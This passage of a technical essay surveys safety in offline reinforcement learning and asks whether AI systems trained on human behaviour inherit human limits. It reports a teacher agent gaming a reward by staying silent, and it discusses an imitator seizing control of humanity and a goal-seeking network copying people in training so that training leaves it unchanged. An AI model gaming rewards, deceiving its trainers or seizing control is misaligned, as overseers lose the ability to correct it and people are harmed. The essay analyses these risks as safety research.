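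Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem with a constraint that nobody gave it:

$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\big[\mu(s_t,a_t)=0\big]\Big]\le 0$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward recorded in the log, whether or not it is correct, and $\mu$ is the log's distribution of state-action pairs. The constraint forbids any pair that is not in the log.

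The proof relies on the log giving rewards only for the moves it records. A reward function that matches the log on those moves and imposes a huge penalty on all others therefore fits the data just as well as the true one. A pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible under every reward function that fits, including this one, which would be impossible if its policy often left the data.

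### What the theorem requires

The main theorem requires a finite coverage coefficient, a large dataset and an algorithm that is pessimistic enough for the policy to earn a high true return despite a wrong reward. The data must also have a *positive bias*, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one.

Hopper's data has this bias because each recording stops when the robot falls, so a policy can stay within the data for long only by keeping the robot upright. In HalfCheetah, the running robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps regardless of quality, and training with wrong rewards did no better than cloning in most cases. The results also depend on the algorithm. On data from a half-trained two-legged walking robot, Conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward but between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones.

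The safety corollary does not depend on the reward. If the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy stays within the log's support, then with high probability the learned policy visits only safe states. The data need not come from safe behavior, since researchers can delete the unsafe states afterwards.

Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, where simulated robots press buttons, push objects, travel to goals or move in circles, and unsafe events carry a cost. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 datasets and PSPI on six. The best specialized method for each dataset, which had access to the costs, stayed within it on seven. On the four circle tasks, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6.0 times the limit. The researchers suspect that these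 datasets are hard to learn from, because the specialized methods also struggled with them.

These results are good for algorithms not designed for safety, but they fall well short of high-probability safety. The researchers also chose each algorithm's settings by running the trained policies, as the benchmark's procedure does.

The corollary holds only if the log contains no harm. In Hopper, the researchers had to remove the transitions in which the robot fell, because otherwise a policy could fall and still stay within the data. The hospital log from Michigan contains deaths, so a policy can stay within that log and still let patients die. To avoid those deaths, the policy needs either correct rewards or a log that contains no deaths.

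### Safe journeys that add up to an unsafe one

The corollary sorts states into safe and unsafe, but some harms build up over time, such as a patient's exposure to radiation. In the hundred-trajectory example, suppose the moves from A to E and from E to D each add one unit of harm, and every other move adds none. The total for any journey may not exceed one unit.

| Path | Return | Cost | Per 100 journeys in the log | Per 100 journeys of the clone | Per 100 journeys of the return-maximizing policy |
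|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → F | 4 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| A → E → B | 3 | 1 | 45 | 36.8 | 0 |
| A → E → D | 7 | 2 | 0 | 8.2 | 90 |
| C → E → D | 5 | 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 10 |
| C → E → B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 | 0 |

Every recorded journey obeys the limit, but the best path made by joining parts of those journeys breaks it. The clone breaks the limit on one in eleven of its journeys from A, and the policy that maximizes return breaks it every time. Both policies use only recorded moves and visit only places where recorded travelers stayed within the limit. Pessimism about untried moves doesn't prevent the violation, because the path contains none.

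The clone's average cost is 0.55 per journey, exactly the same as the log's, because the earlier result that a perfect clone earns the log's average reward also applies to costs. Checking only the average would miss that about eight in every hundred journeys now break the limit.

If costs are never negative, a path made of $m$ fragments costs at most $m$ times as much as the most expensive recorded journey, because no fragment can cost more than the journey it came from. Here $m$ is 2 and the most expensive journey costs 1, so the bound is 2, which the path reaches. But a policy that chooses its actions state by state may switch trajectories at almost every step, so $m$ can be large in a long task.

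### Recording the cost so far

One remedy is to include the cost so far in the state. E then becomes two states, because travelers from A arrive having spent one unit and travelers from C arrive having spent nothing. As we saw earlier, a learner that keeps these two groups apart sends travelers from A to F. This removes the breach, but it also removes the gain of 3 from joining the fragments.

This remedy works for any limit on a total that someone can count. If every recorded journey obeyed the limit, no state in the log has a running total above it. A policy that stays within the recorded states therefore cannot exceed the limit, and the corollary applies again.

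The learner can still join paths from travelers with equal totals. If the move from A to E cost nothing, both groups would arrive at E with a total of zero, and A → E → D would cost 1 and return 7. However, the remedy also blocks some harmless joins. If the limit were 2 instead of 1, A → E → D would be allowed, but the two groups would still reach E with different totals, so the learner would still find no path from A to D.

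It also spreads the data more thinly. If costs are whole numbers and the limit is 25 units, each original state can become as many as 26 states, each with only a fraction of the original state's records.

### Two drugs that nobody combined

A harm can be counted only if it is known to exist. Suppose a hospital treats 3,000 similar patients for two days. A thousand receive drug X on the first day and nothing on the second, another thousand receive nothing on the first day and drug Y on the second, and the rest receive neither drug. Each drug relieves a symptom and earns a reward of 1 on the day the doctor gives it, but together they cause fatal bleeding. The doctors know this and check each patient's chart, but the log describes patients only by their vital signs, which are the same for all 3,000 on the second day.

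The learner treats all these patients as being in the same state on the second day. Giving Y is worth 1 there and giving nothing is worth 0, so a Bellman backup assigns a value of 2 to giving X on the first day. The learned policy gives both drugs to every patient, which kills them. Its estimated return is 2, more than any recorded patient earned. A behavior-cloned policy gives X to a third of the patients and, independently, Y to a third of them, so one patient in nine gets both.

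Pessimism offers no protection because the log contains a thousand examples of each drug in the state where the policy gives it. More patients from the same doctors would not help either. The doctors avoided the combination, so the log contains no case of bleeding from which a learner could detect the danger.

If the state included the earlier drug, the log would contain no case of Y given after X, and a support constraint would forbid the combination. The state must therefore include whatever the doctors' caution depended on. Murray and colleagues objected that the septic-shock study left earlier treatment out of its patient descriptions, and this omission is also a safety problem.

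### How far can a small risk grow?

Even when the state is complete, a policy can turn a rare accident into a common one. Suppose the learned policy never takes an action more than $k$ times as often as the behavior policy $\beta$ did in the same state. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment responds in the same way to both policies, so its part cancels when we compare them over $H$ decisions:

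$$\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\;\le\;k^H$$

With $k=2$ and $H=10$, the probability can grow by a factor of 1,024. For example, suppose an operator opens a valve half the time at each of ten steps, and the tank bursts only if the valve is opened at all ten. The tank then bursts once in 1,024 runs. A policy that always opens the valve only doubles how often it is opened at each step, but it bursts the tank every time.

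The risk of harm from a single action grows much more slowly than the risk from a combination of actions. If the behavior policy takes a disastrous action at most once in a million decisions in any state, the learned policy takes it at most twice in a million, so the chance of disaster over ten steps is at most 20 in a million. If the disaster requires a particular combination of ten actions, and the behavior policy produces that combination once in a million runs, the learned policy produces it at most 1,024 times in a million, or about once in a thousand.

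Requiring only that actions appear in the log doesn't limit $k$. If the learned policy always takes an action that appears once in a million logged decisions, $k$ is a million. Kumar and colleagues forbade actions with a probability below $\varepsilon$, which limits $k$ to $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this still allows growth by a factor of ten billion over ten steps, so the bound is almost useless.

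A penalty on changes in action frequency does better. The KL-penalized policy described earlier multiplies an action's frequency by at most $e^{(Q_{\max}-Q_{\min})/\alpha}$, where $Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values in the state. At E, where the values are 5 and 1, this limit is about 2.7 with $\alpha=4$ and about 55 with $\alpha=1$. Raising $\alpha$ for safety also lowers the return, as the earlier comparison at E showed.

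All these limits assume that whole trajectories were produced by following $\beta$. If $\beta$ is estimated by counting actions in a log that mixes several people, it describes the clone, which may behave like none of them. In the maze, the clone has $k=1$, the strictest limit, but it raised the probability of a breach from zero to 9 percent for travelers from A. Unless the state contains the relevant history, no limit on single actions bounds how much a risk can grow relative to what the people in the log did.

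### Limiting whole trajectories

A limit on whole trajectories avoids this compounding. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a rule for choosing actions. It starts from a base distribution that people consider reasonably safe, such as human behavior. It ranks the options by expected score, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities.

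If the options are whole trajectories, each one that remains becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before and the others become impossible. Adding up the trajectories that lead to some harmful event $B$ gives

$$P_q(B)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,P_\beta(B)$$

With $q=0.1$, no event can become more than ten times as likely, however many steps the task has. A harm that occurred once in a million trajectories would occur at most once in 100,000. The rule's main attraction is that nobody has to specify the harm in advance. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score among all rules that keep this cap for every possible harm.

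The cap disappears if the program applies the rule to each decision separately. Each step can then multiply a probability by $1/q$, so with ten steps and $q=0.1$ a probability can again grow by a factor of ten billion. In a random environment, the program can't choose which trajectory it gets, so it has to choose among complete policies, for example by following one recorded doctor's way of working throughout a stay.

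Limiting whole trajectories also gives up the gain from joining fragments. A quantilizer with $q=1/2$ keeps the half of the recorded journeys from A that went to F, for a return of 4. It never takes the path from A to D, because that path has a base probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by $1/q$. If the base is the clone instead, the best one-eleventh of journeys from A are those that end at D, so a quantilizer with $q=1/11$ takes that path every time and always breaks the cost limit. The cap still holds, since the probability has grown from 1/11 to 1, a factor of $1/q$, but it doesn't make the policy safe because the clone was already unsafe.

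The cap is useful only if the harm is rare in the base distribution, and a log provides only limited evidence of that. If a harm never occurred in 36,570 independent hospital stays, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 12,000, at 95 percent confidence. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ could raise that rate to about one in 1,200.

Selecting the best tenth of the logged trajectories resembles a quantilizer with $q=0.1$, which makes no trajectory more than ten times as likely as it was in the log. This cap doesn't carry over to a policy cloned state by state from the selection, because the policy can combine parts of different trajectories.

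### Limiting the average cost

Safe offline reinforcement learning addresses these problems directly. It usually assigns each transition a cost as well as a reward, and seeks the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays below a limit. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, WSAC. It trains a policy against two value estimates, one for reward and one for cost, that are optimized to find cases where the policy does worse than a reference policy, such as a factory's current practice.

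They prove that WSAC can outperform any reference policy that the log covers well enough, while keeping the same level of safety. Earlier guarantees for this problem required the log to cover all policies. Wei and colleagues object that a safe log could never do so, because someone would have had to record every dangerous action in every dangerous state. Their own condition concerns only the policy $\pi$ that the method competes with:

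$$C^\pi=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\left(\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\right)^2\right]}$$

This is an averaged version of the coverage coefficient, so it can stay small even when the ratio is very large for a few rare pairs.

This guarantee limits only the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it while many individual trajectories exceed the limit. In the maze, suppose the average cost per journey must not exceed 1. From A, the best policy then sends half of the travelers to F and the other half through E to D. Of every 100 journeys, 45 have a cost of 0, 45 have a cost of 2, and the 10 from C have a cost of 1. The average cost is exactly 1, and the average return is 5.45, well above the log's 3.65. Yet 45% of the travelers exceed the limit, which every recorded traveler obeyed. This may be acceptable if the cost is fuel, since one driver can use less to offset another who uses more, but it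 isn't acceptable if the cost is a toxic dose.

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, criticize most existing methods for a related reason. These methods turn an overall limit into constraints at each time step and lose information about the sequence, which makes the policy either too cautious or unsafe. Their method, TraC, sorts the recorded trajectories into desirable ones, which are safe and have high returns, and undesirable ones, which are unsafe or have low returns. It then trains the policy so that a classifier can tell the two groups apart by the score

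$$\psi(\tau,\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a clone of the whole log. Apart from the discount and the constant $\alpha$, the score is the logarithm of the product in the $k^H$ bound. It measures how much more likely the policy has made a trajectory than the clone would. Training raises this factor for desirable trajectories and lowers it for undesirable ones.

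Gong and colleagues tested TraC on 38 simulated control tasks and report higher rewards and fewer violations than competing methods on most of them. But the classifier can only learn about trajectories in the log. In the maze, the log doesn't contain A → E → D, so that path is in neither group. With suitable settings, TraC would still send travelers from A to F, because A → E → B has the lowest return in the log and would count as undesirable, so the policy would be safe for a reason unrelated to the cost limit.

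### Training only inside a safe set

Another approach excludes unsafe states from training. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, note that the usual constraints of offline reinforcement learning do not imply safety, because the dataset may contain unsafe states and the learned policy may leave the safe region. They start with a behavior policy that is assumed never to leave a safe set of states. This policy can be a hand-written controller or one cloned from a safe dataset. It needs to vary its actions but does not need to be good at the task.

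Keeping the data safe adds to the risk of extrapolation error, because the data contains no example of a dangerous action going wrong. The method therefore ties the value estimates to the behavior policy $\pi_b$ by using the following target for each update:

$$y=r+\gamma\lambda\,\ln\sum_{a'}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda}$$

The sum acts as a softened maximum that gives common actions more weight, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the behavior policy's frequencies matter. In practice, the researchers mix a little random choice into $\pi_b$ here so that no action has zero probability.

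The researchers tested the method on two small problems. In FrozenLake, a program must cross a 16-square grid without falling into a hole. From the same safe behavior, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning, and it gave lower values to squares near the holes. In CartPole, a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Compared with six other methods, the method usually kept the pole closer to vertical at the same return. It did poorly in the most restricted settings, which the researchers attribute to an inaccurate estimate of the behavior policy. Some of the other methods did better there because they extrapolated beyond the data.

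The safe set is a set of states, so the method has the same limitation as the corollary. In the maze, with $\lambda=1$ and without the added randomness, the method's formula gives E a value of about 3.37 and the move from A to E about 5.37, compared with 4 for the move to F. The policy sends 80 percent of travelers from A to E and 92 percent of those on to D. About 74 percent of journeys from A therefore break the cost limit, even though every state along the way is in the safe set.

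### Choosing whole trajectories

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, restrict the data instead of the algorithm. They learn a safety score from pairs of short clips, labeled only by which clip is safer. They use the score to rank whole trajectories, keep those above a threshold and train a policy to imitate them. To set the threshold, they draw 200 trajectories at random and ask whether each one's total cost exceeded the limit.

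The method then either certifies the selection or returns no certificate. In its standard setting, the chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe is at most 10 percent. That limit of a quarter is loose, but when the researchers lowered the limit to one in twenty, the method could not certify any selection.

They chose whole trajectories because reweighting single steps failed even when the weights came from the true costs. On two of the simulated running tasks, versions that used the true costs reached costs of 235 and 169 against a limit of 20. They explain this failure with the example of a corridor of $T$ steps. At each step, a walker takes either a safe action or a risky one, and a single risky action breaks the limit. The state records only the step number. A fifth of the recorded walkers are experts who always act safely, and the others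 act safely 70 percent of the time, independently at each step.

At every step, 76 percent of the recorded actions are safe. A clone reproduces that frequency but not the fact that an expert who was safe at one step will be safe at the next. Its chance of completing the corridor safely is therefore $0.76^T$. Reweighting can favor safe actions over risky ones by a factor $W$, which raises the chance of a safe action at each step to

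$$\frac{0.76\,W}{0.76\,W+0.24}$$

With $W=20$, the limit that the researchers used in practice, this is 98.4 percent. The chances of a completely safe walk are:

| Steps in the corridor | Recorded walkers | Clone | Reweighted clone, $W=20$ | Clone of the safe walks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 6% | 85% | 100% |
| 100 | 20% | almost 0 | 21% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 20% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 100% |

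Reweighting would need a factor of about 31,000 to make 99 percent of the 1,000-step walks safe, and that factor grows in proportion to the corridor's length. Selecting the safe walks requires only one safe walk in the log. Selection keeps the experts' walks whole, while reweighting breaks them into separate steps and mixes those with everyone else's.

The corridor is a favorable case for selection because its limit is zero. Every selected walk contains only safe actions, so any mixture of them is safe too. When the limit is above zero, a mixture of trajectories that each obey it can still break it. In the maze, all 100 recorded journeys obey the limit, so a perfect selection keeps all of them, yet the clone breaks the limit on one in eleven journeys from A. This can happen because the clone learns state by state and can combine parts of different journeys, even if they were selected whole.

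Haroon and Fleming tested their method on 15 benchmark tasks with cost limits of 20 or 25. The clone's average cost stayed within the limit on 12 tasks, although the method issued a certificate for only four. Cloning only the trajectories that actually obeyed the limit, which requires a label for every trajectory, also succeeded on 12. Although its training data contained no unsafe trajectory, this approach failed on PointButton2, with an average cost of 32.9, and on PointCircle2, with 44.2, both against a limit of 25. The researchers attribute the failures to cloning errors and to trajectories with costs just under the limit. Joining fragments of different trajectories could also contribute, but they did not test for it.

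Their explanation for the successes is consistent with the bound on joined costs. The learned score ranks trajectories by how far their costs are from the limit, so selecting by score leaves a margin that selecting by a yes-or-no label does not. If every selected trajectory has a cost of at most half the limit, a path made of fragments from two of them can't exceed the limit.

The certificate covers only the training data, so a policy cloned from that data can still be unsafe. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5 percent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the cloned policy's average cost was 58.9 against a limit of 20. The selected data is still useful to other methods. A version of Decision Transformer that takes a cost limit as an input exceeded the limit by nearly half on two navigation tasks when trained on all the data. After retraining on certified selections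 from four tasks, it stayed within the limit in all 36 runs.

The researchers had to run the finished policies to learn how safe they were. When they pooled the episodes from all 15 tasks, the upper confidence bound on the share that exceeded the limit was about 22 percent, compared with 63 percent for a policy cloned from the full log. This check is easy in a simulator, but in a hospital it would mean treating patients with the policy before anyone knew whether it was safe.

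## Would the same limit hold for AI systems trained on human behavior?

A language model starts out as a behavioral clone. Its log is text that people wrote, its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Some researchers argue that a system that copies people closely enough inherits their limits, and that these limits rule out the worst disasters.

### The argument that imitators are safe

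Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a program that took total control over humanity and let it die out would be a very poor imitation of a person. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people who had it would accept human extinction. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from a person.

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments for the opposite view. One is that an imitator might learn "do this task in the best possible way" because it is a simpler rule than "do this task as a person would." Following that rule could lead it to seize control of whatever might interfere, since that could be part of the surest way to achieve almost any goal. They reply that no person has ever planned like that, so the rule fits the training data badly, and a capable learner would find one that fits better.

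Cohen and Hutter also discuss an argument that they trace to Hubinger and colleagues. A goal-seeking part of the network might copy people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that the network would also need a part that works out what a person would do. Since the goal-seeking part would do nothing but approve that answer, training would tend to replace the goal-seeking part with something more useful. They admit that their reply is not conclusive.

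They also discuss an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligent machine and acts out the ending. Human authors can describe a machine conquering a fictional world, but they can't write a plan that would work in the real one, so a program that imitates them would not write one either.

The claim also has a formal version. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that keeps several plausible models of its demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the demonstrator the rest of the time. If three models give a left turn 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and a right turn 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the imitator turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, this method bounds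 its probability with the imitator in charge, and the requests for help quickly become rarer.

### Good habits or missing abilities?

Perhaps no one has taken control of humanity because no one could. Records of people who lacked a power are weak evidence of what they would do with it. An AI system that imitates people might still be safe because it lacks the same power, but only until someone makes it more capable.

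Companies that want a system to outperform its experts have a strong incentive to go beyond cloning, because even a perfect clone only matches the average performance in the log. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes recent theoretical results in which a clone's guarantee does not get worse on long tasks, but the guarantee compares the clone with the expert it copies, so it doesn't show that the clone can do better than that expert.

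Some proposals would keep imitation but have many copies of the imitator work on a problem together, then train the next imitator on their joint output. Each round can move the imitator's behavior further from that of the original people, so the bound on dangerous events grows with the number of rounds. Optimizing for a reward is more common.

Optimizing over human records can combine steps that people took into a plan that no person followed. Suppose a company pays a new supplier only after one clerk registers the supplier and a colleague approves the payment. Every invoice appears in the log twice with the status "registered", once when the clerk passes it on and once when the colleague approves it. If the state includes only the invoice's status, a policy cloned from the log approves half of the registered invoices without passing them to a colleague. If the reward favors speed, a Bellman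 backup assigns a higher value to approving immediately, so the learned policy never passes an invoice on.

People took each step thousands of times, but no clerk took both for the same supplier, and that separation protected the company against fraud. As with the two drugs, the log would rule out the combination if the state recorded who had registered the supplier.

### When the state is the whole conversation

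A language model reads the text so far, so its state includes the history, up to a maximum length. If a model cloned human writing perfectly and treated every history as unique, it would produce each complete text exactly as often as people did and would never combine two of them.

An offline learner would have no way to stitch recorded texts together either. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes language tasks as tree-shaped and deterministic, which means that only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Following recorded steps to the end therefore always reproduces a recorded text, so a policy that takes only those steps can't do better than the best text in the log.

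Conversations leave more room for improvement because the other speaker's replies vary. Suppose two support agents open with the same question, and customers answer "yes" or "no" equally often. One agent scores 10 after "yes" and 0 after "no," and the other does the reverse, so both average 5. A learner that copies whichever agent did better after each answer averages 10, although each of its conversations matches one in the log.

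To produce a conversation that nobody had, the learner must treat different histories as the same situation. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, calculated the cost of not doing so. They took a pessimistic offline method with good guarantees and replaced its states with complete histories. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its shortfall against the best policy is at most

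$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{H}|H^3}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal{H}|H^2}{N}$$

where $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient, $N$ the number of records, $H$ the number of steps and $|\mathcal{H}|$ the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with $H$.

The word game Wordle shows how fast this number grows. A player has six guesses at a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, the game marks each letter with one of three colors to show whether it is in the word and in the right place. That makes $3^5=243$ color patterns, so the feedback before the last guess could in principle follow any of $243^5$, or about 847 billion, sequences. Many of these are impossible, and almost none would occur twice in a log of ordinary size. But the player only needs the feedback to work out which words are still possible.

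Hong and colleagues' remedy is to train the network to group histories that call for the same decisions. They define the distance between two histories $h$ and $h'$ as

$$d(h,h')=|r(h)-r(h')|+W\big(P(\cdot\mid h),\,P(\cdot\mid h')\big)$$

where $r$ is the expected next reward, $P$ is the distribution of what comes next and $W$ measures how much two distributions differ. Two Wordle histories that leave the same words possible are at distance zero for a player who guesses the same way after both. If the learner groups histories by this distance, the number of groups replaces $|\mathcal{H}|$ in the bound, at the price of an extra term for errors in the grouping.

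### Learning values for words

Researchers have tried to learn values from recorded dialogue for many years. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, adapted implicit Q-learning to language models. One copy of GPT-2, a small language model, learns to imitate the logged text. Another learns the value of each possible next token given the preceding text, using the expectile loss described earlier. During generation, the method raises the first copy's probabilities for tokens with high estimated values, as the KL-penalized policy does.

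Snell and colleagues illustrate the benefit with film reviews. In their example, sentences that begin "The movie wasn't" are usually negative, but the most positive sentences also begin that way. A single round of policy improvement avoids that opening, just as it avoided E in the maze. The best sentence is already in the log, so the method can succeed by finding a rare good path, without joining fragments. The same is true of the artificial Wordle dataset they built to test the idea, because one of the three policies that produced it was already very good.

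Their main dialogue test is a game in which a program asks questions about an image it can't see. It loses one point for each turn in which another model can't identify the image from the dialogue. Two further versions subtract points when the other speaker gives uninformative answers. Higher scores are better, and the standard errors are roughly 0.1 to 0.35:

| Method | Standard game | Penalty for "yes" and "no" | Penalty for all low-information answers |
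|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Cloning the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| One round of improvement | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Implicit language Q-learning | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

The recorded dialogues were already close to optimal for the standard game, and the method gained nothing there. When the researchers changed the reward, the same dialogues became poor examples, and the method did much better than cloning the best of them. This is the closest the experiment comes to a comparison with the best recorded conversations. A simulator answered the questions, and the researchers reported each method's best setting, which they could find only by running the policies.

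They also trained the method on four million Reddit comments. A toxicity filter flagged none of the comments it wrote, but flagged some written by a model trained only to imitate non-toxic comments. A single round of improvement did equally well, so the result isn't evidence of stitching.

Hong and colleagues used Wordle games that people had posted on Twitter, and scored each game by its number of wrong guesses. A policy cloned from all the games averaged 2.83, and implicit language Q-learning averaged 2.21. Cloning only the best quarter of the games did worse, at 3.02, perhaps because short games are often lucky. Adding their grouping objective to implicit language Q-learning lowered its average only slightly, to 2.19. They found that ordinary training had already reduced the grouping error, which suggests that the value network had already learned which histories to treat alike. Unlike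 most conversations, though, Wordle has a clear hidden state.

### Newer methods for dialogue and agents

Bootstrapped value estimates are fragile when applied to text. *Grounded in Reality* (2025), which trains a language model on logs of goal-directed dialogue, notes that the possible histories and questions are effectively infinite. A value network must therefore estimate values for many questions that aren't in the logs, and each backup can spread its errors. The paper's method avoids long-range value estimates and uses supervised learning, with targets based on what happened later in the recorded dialogue.

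*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) also uses a form of cloning, one that weights the recorded examples by reward. It reports major gains in reward and language quality over methods based on plain fine-tuning and on direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The conversations came from a language model sampled at different levels of randomness, so the results do not show how well the method would work on human records. Like filtering, weighting conversations by their own rewards gives little credit to a good opening if the conversation ended badly.

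*QLASS* (2025) uses a value network to guide a language agent's search, but trains the network by supervised learning. It argues against ordinary deep Q-learning because a language agent has unlimited possible actions, compared with at most 18 in an Atari game, and few rewards to learn from.

Another approach defines actions more broadly. *Planning without Search* (2025) trains a model on trajectories that include mistakes to predict how likely an agent is to reach a goal. The model evaluates the agent's stated plan for its next message, such as appealing to an organization's credibility, and ignores the wording. Many different sentences then count as the same move, so more of the recorded conversations should overlap. A language model produced the trajectories used in the experiments.

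*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several observable user behaviors, whereas earlier methods predicted a single score. This makes it easier to see what the program is optimizing for, but it does not settle which conversations count as being in the same state.

### A predictor's support is wider than people's

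Implicit language Q-learning reweights the probabilities of a clone, a model trained to imitate human behavior, so the system can only do things to which the clone gives some probability. But that range is wider than the range of things the people it copies would do.

In the maze, 55 travelers reached E, and none took the dead-end exit X. Suppose a predictor adds one to the count for each exit so that no exit has zero probability. It gives B a probability of 46/58, D 11/58 and X 1/58, or about 1.7 percent. At a crossroads that no traveler has reached, it gives each exit the same probability. A policy that may take any action with nonzero probability under this predictor may take X every time.

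Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that an idealized Bayesian predictor has the same weakness. It considers every computable explanation of people's past behavior and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each explanation, another fits the past equally well but predicts different behavior after some new kind of event. Each extra bit of program halves the starting weight, and data from before the event can't favor one explanation over the other. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the predictor still gives the different behavior a probability of roughly one in a million, even if no person would ever choose it.

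An optimizer with a KL penalty can switch to that behavior with a one-time increase of about 20 bits in KL divergence, no matter how long the behavior continues. More data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

Cloning does little to remove these small probabilities. If people never take some action and the clone gives it a 1 percent probability, the clone's average loss rises by only about 0.01 nats per decision (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A policy that always takes that action then has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the clone, but an infinite divergence from the people's behavior. Snell and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when their clone gave some probability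 to extremely unlikely tokens, whose estimated values could be wrong. They added the penalty from Conservative Q-learning to lower those values.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. Their agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral writes the student's part. The reward is another model's score of how positive the student's replies are. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

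The agent learned to say nothing. A silent student counts as neutral, which gives half the maximum reward, so a long series of empty turns reliably produces reward. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent also learned to use single line spacing, which fitted more turns into the conversation. Most of the divergence came early. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself would predict more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence.

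With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that Mixtral would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores the student in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent probably differed more from people than from the model of them. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, the agent was silent no less often with 10 nats and more often with 20. Another language model judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the trained one in 85 percent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 percent at 20.

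The result is bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and the researchers say it does not directly confirm the theorem. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor. The theorem also relies on near-optimal behavior being simple, and silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does show that an optimizer can turn a rare, simple pattern in a clone into its normal behavior, producing a transcript that people would not write even though they use every token in it.

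### Limiting a system to what people might do

The researchers propose replacing the ordinary clone with the imitator that asks for help. If the models it keeps include an accurate model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and it can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. Because the 10-nat budget covers the whole history, it also limits joined plans, much as a quantilizer over whole trajectories does.

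Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a practical scale, so the researchers have not tested it in experiments. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. The system would also need people available to answer its questions, and it could refuse to act when the models disagree.

A broader objection is that the rule fails when people want a system to do what they can't. A cure for malaria might require steps that no researcher would think of taking. A reward for curing malaria would still apply to those steps, even though a record of past habits wouldn't cover them. Cohen and colleagues partly agree. They expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best possible.

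Another suggestion is to compare the system with people at several scales, for example by checking a summary of each conversation as well as its tokens. A summary of the silent lesson would immediately look strange. This check would need testing, because it would also rely on a learned model of what is normal.

### Do large clones join fragments on their own?

We don't yet know whether a large model trained only by cloning can join fragments of human behavior without help. In the maze experiments, cloned networks mostly failed at this, even with ten times more data. Larger networks did better in the box-moving experiments, but those agents learned values and collected their own data. In Wordle, the cloned transformers made more wrong guesses than the value learner trained on the same games, but they were tiny by current standards and started from random weights. None of these experiments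 tested a large model trained on a broad range of human text.

Testing whether the limit holds for a model trained on human text is difficult because researchers have no agreed definition of a state for text. Without one, they can't tell whether two people's records include the same situation, or whether a model's plan is a new combination or a paraphrase of an old plan.

Cloning is also only part of how leading models learn. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 paper, describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents. A fixed log does not limit a system that learns from its own new attempts.
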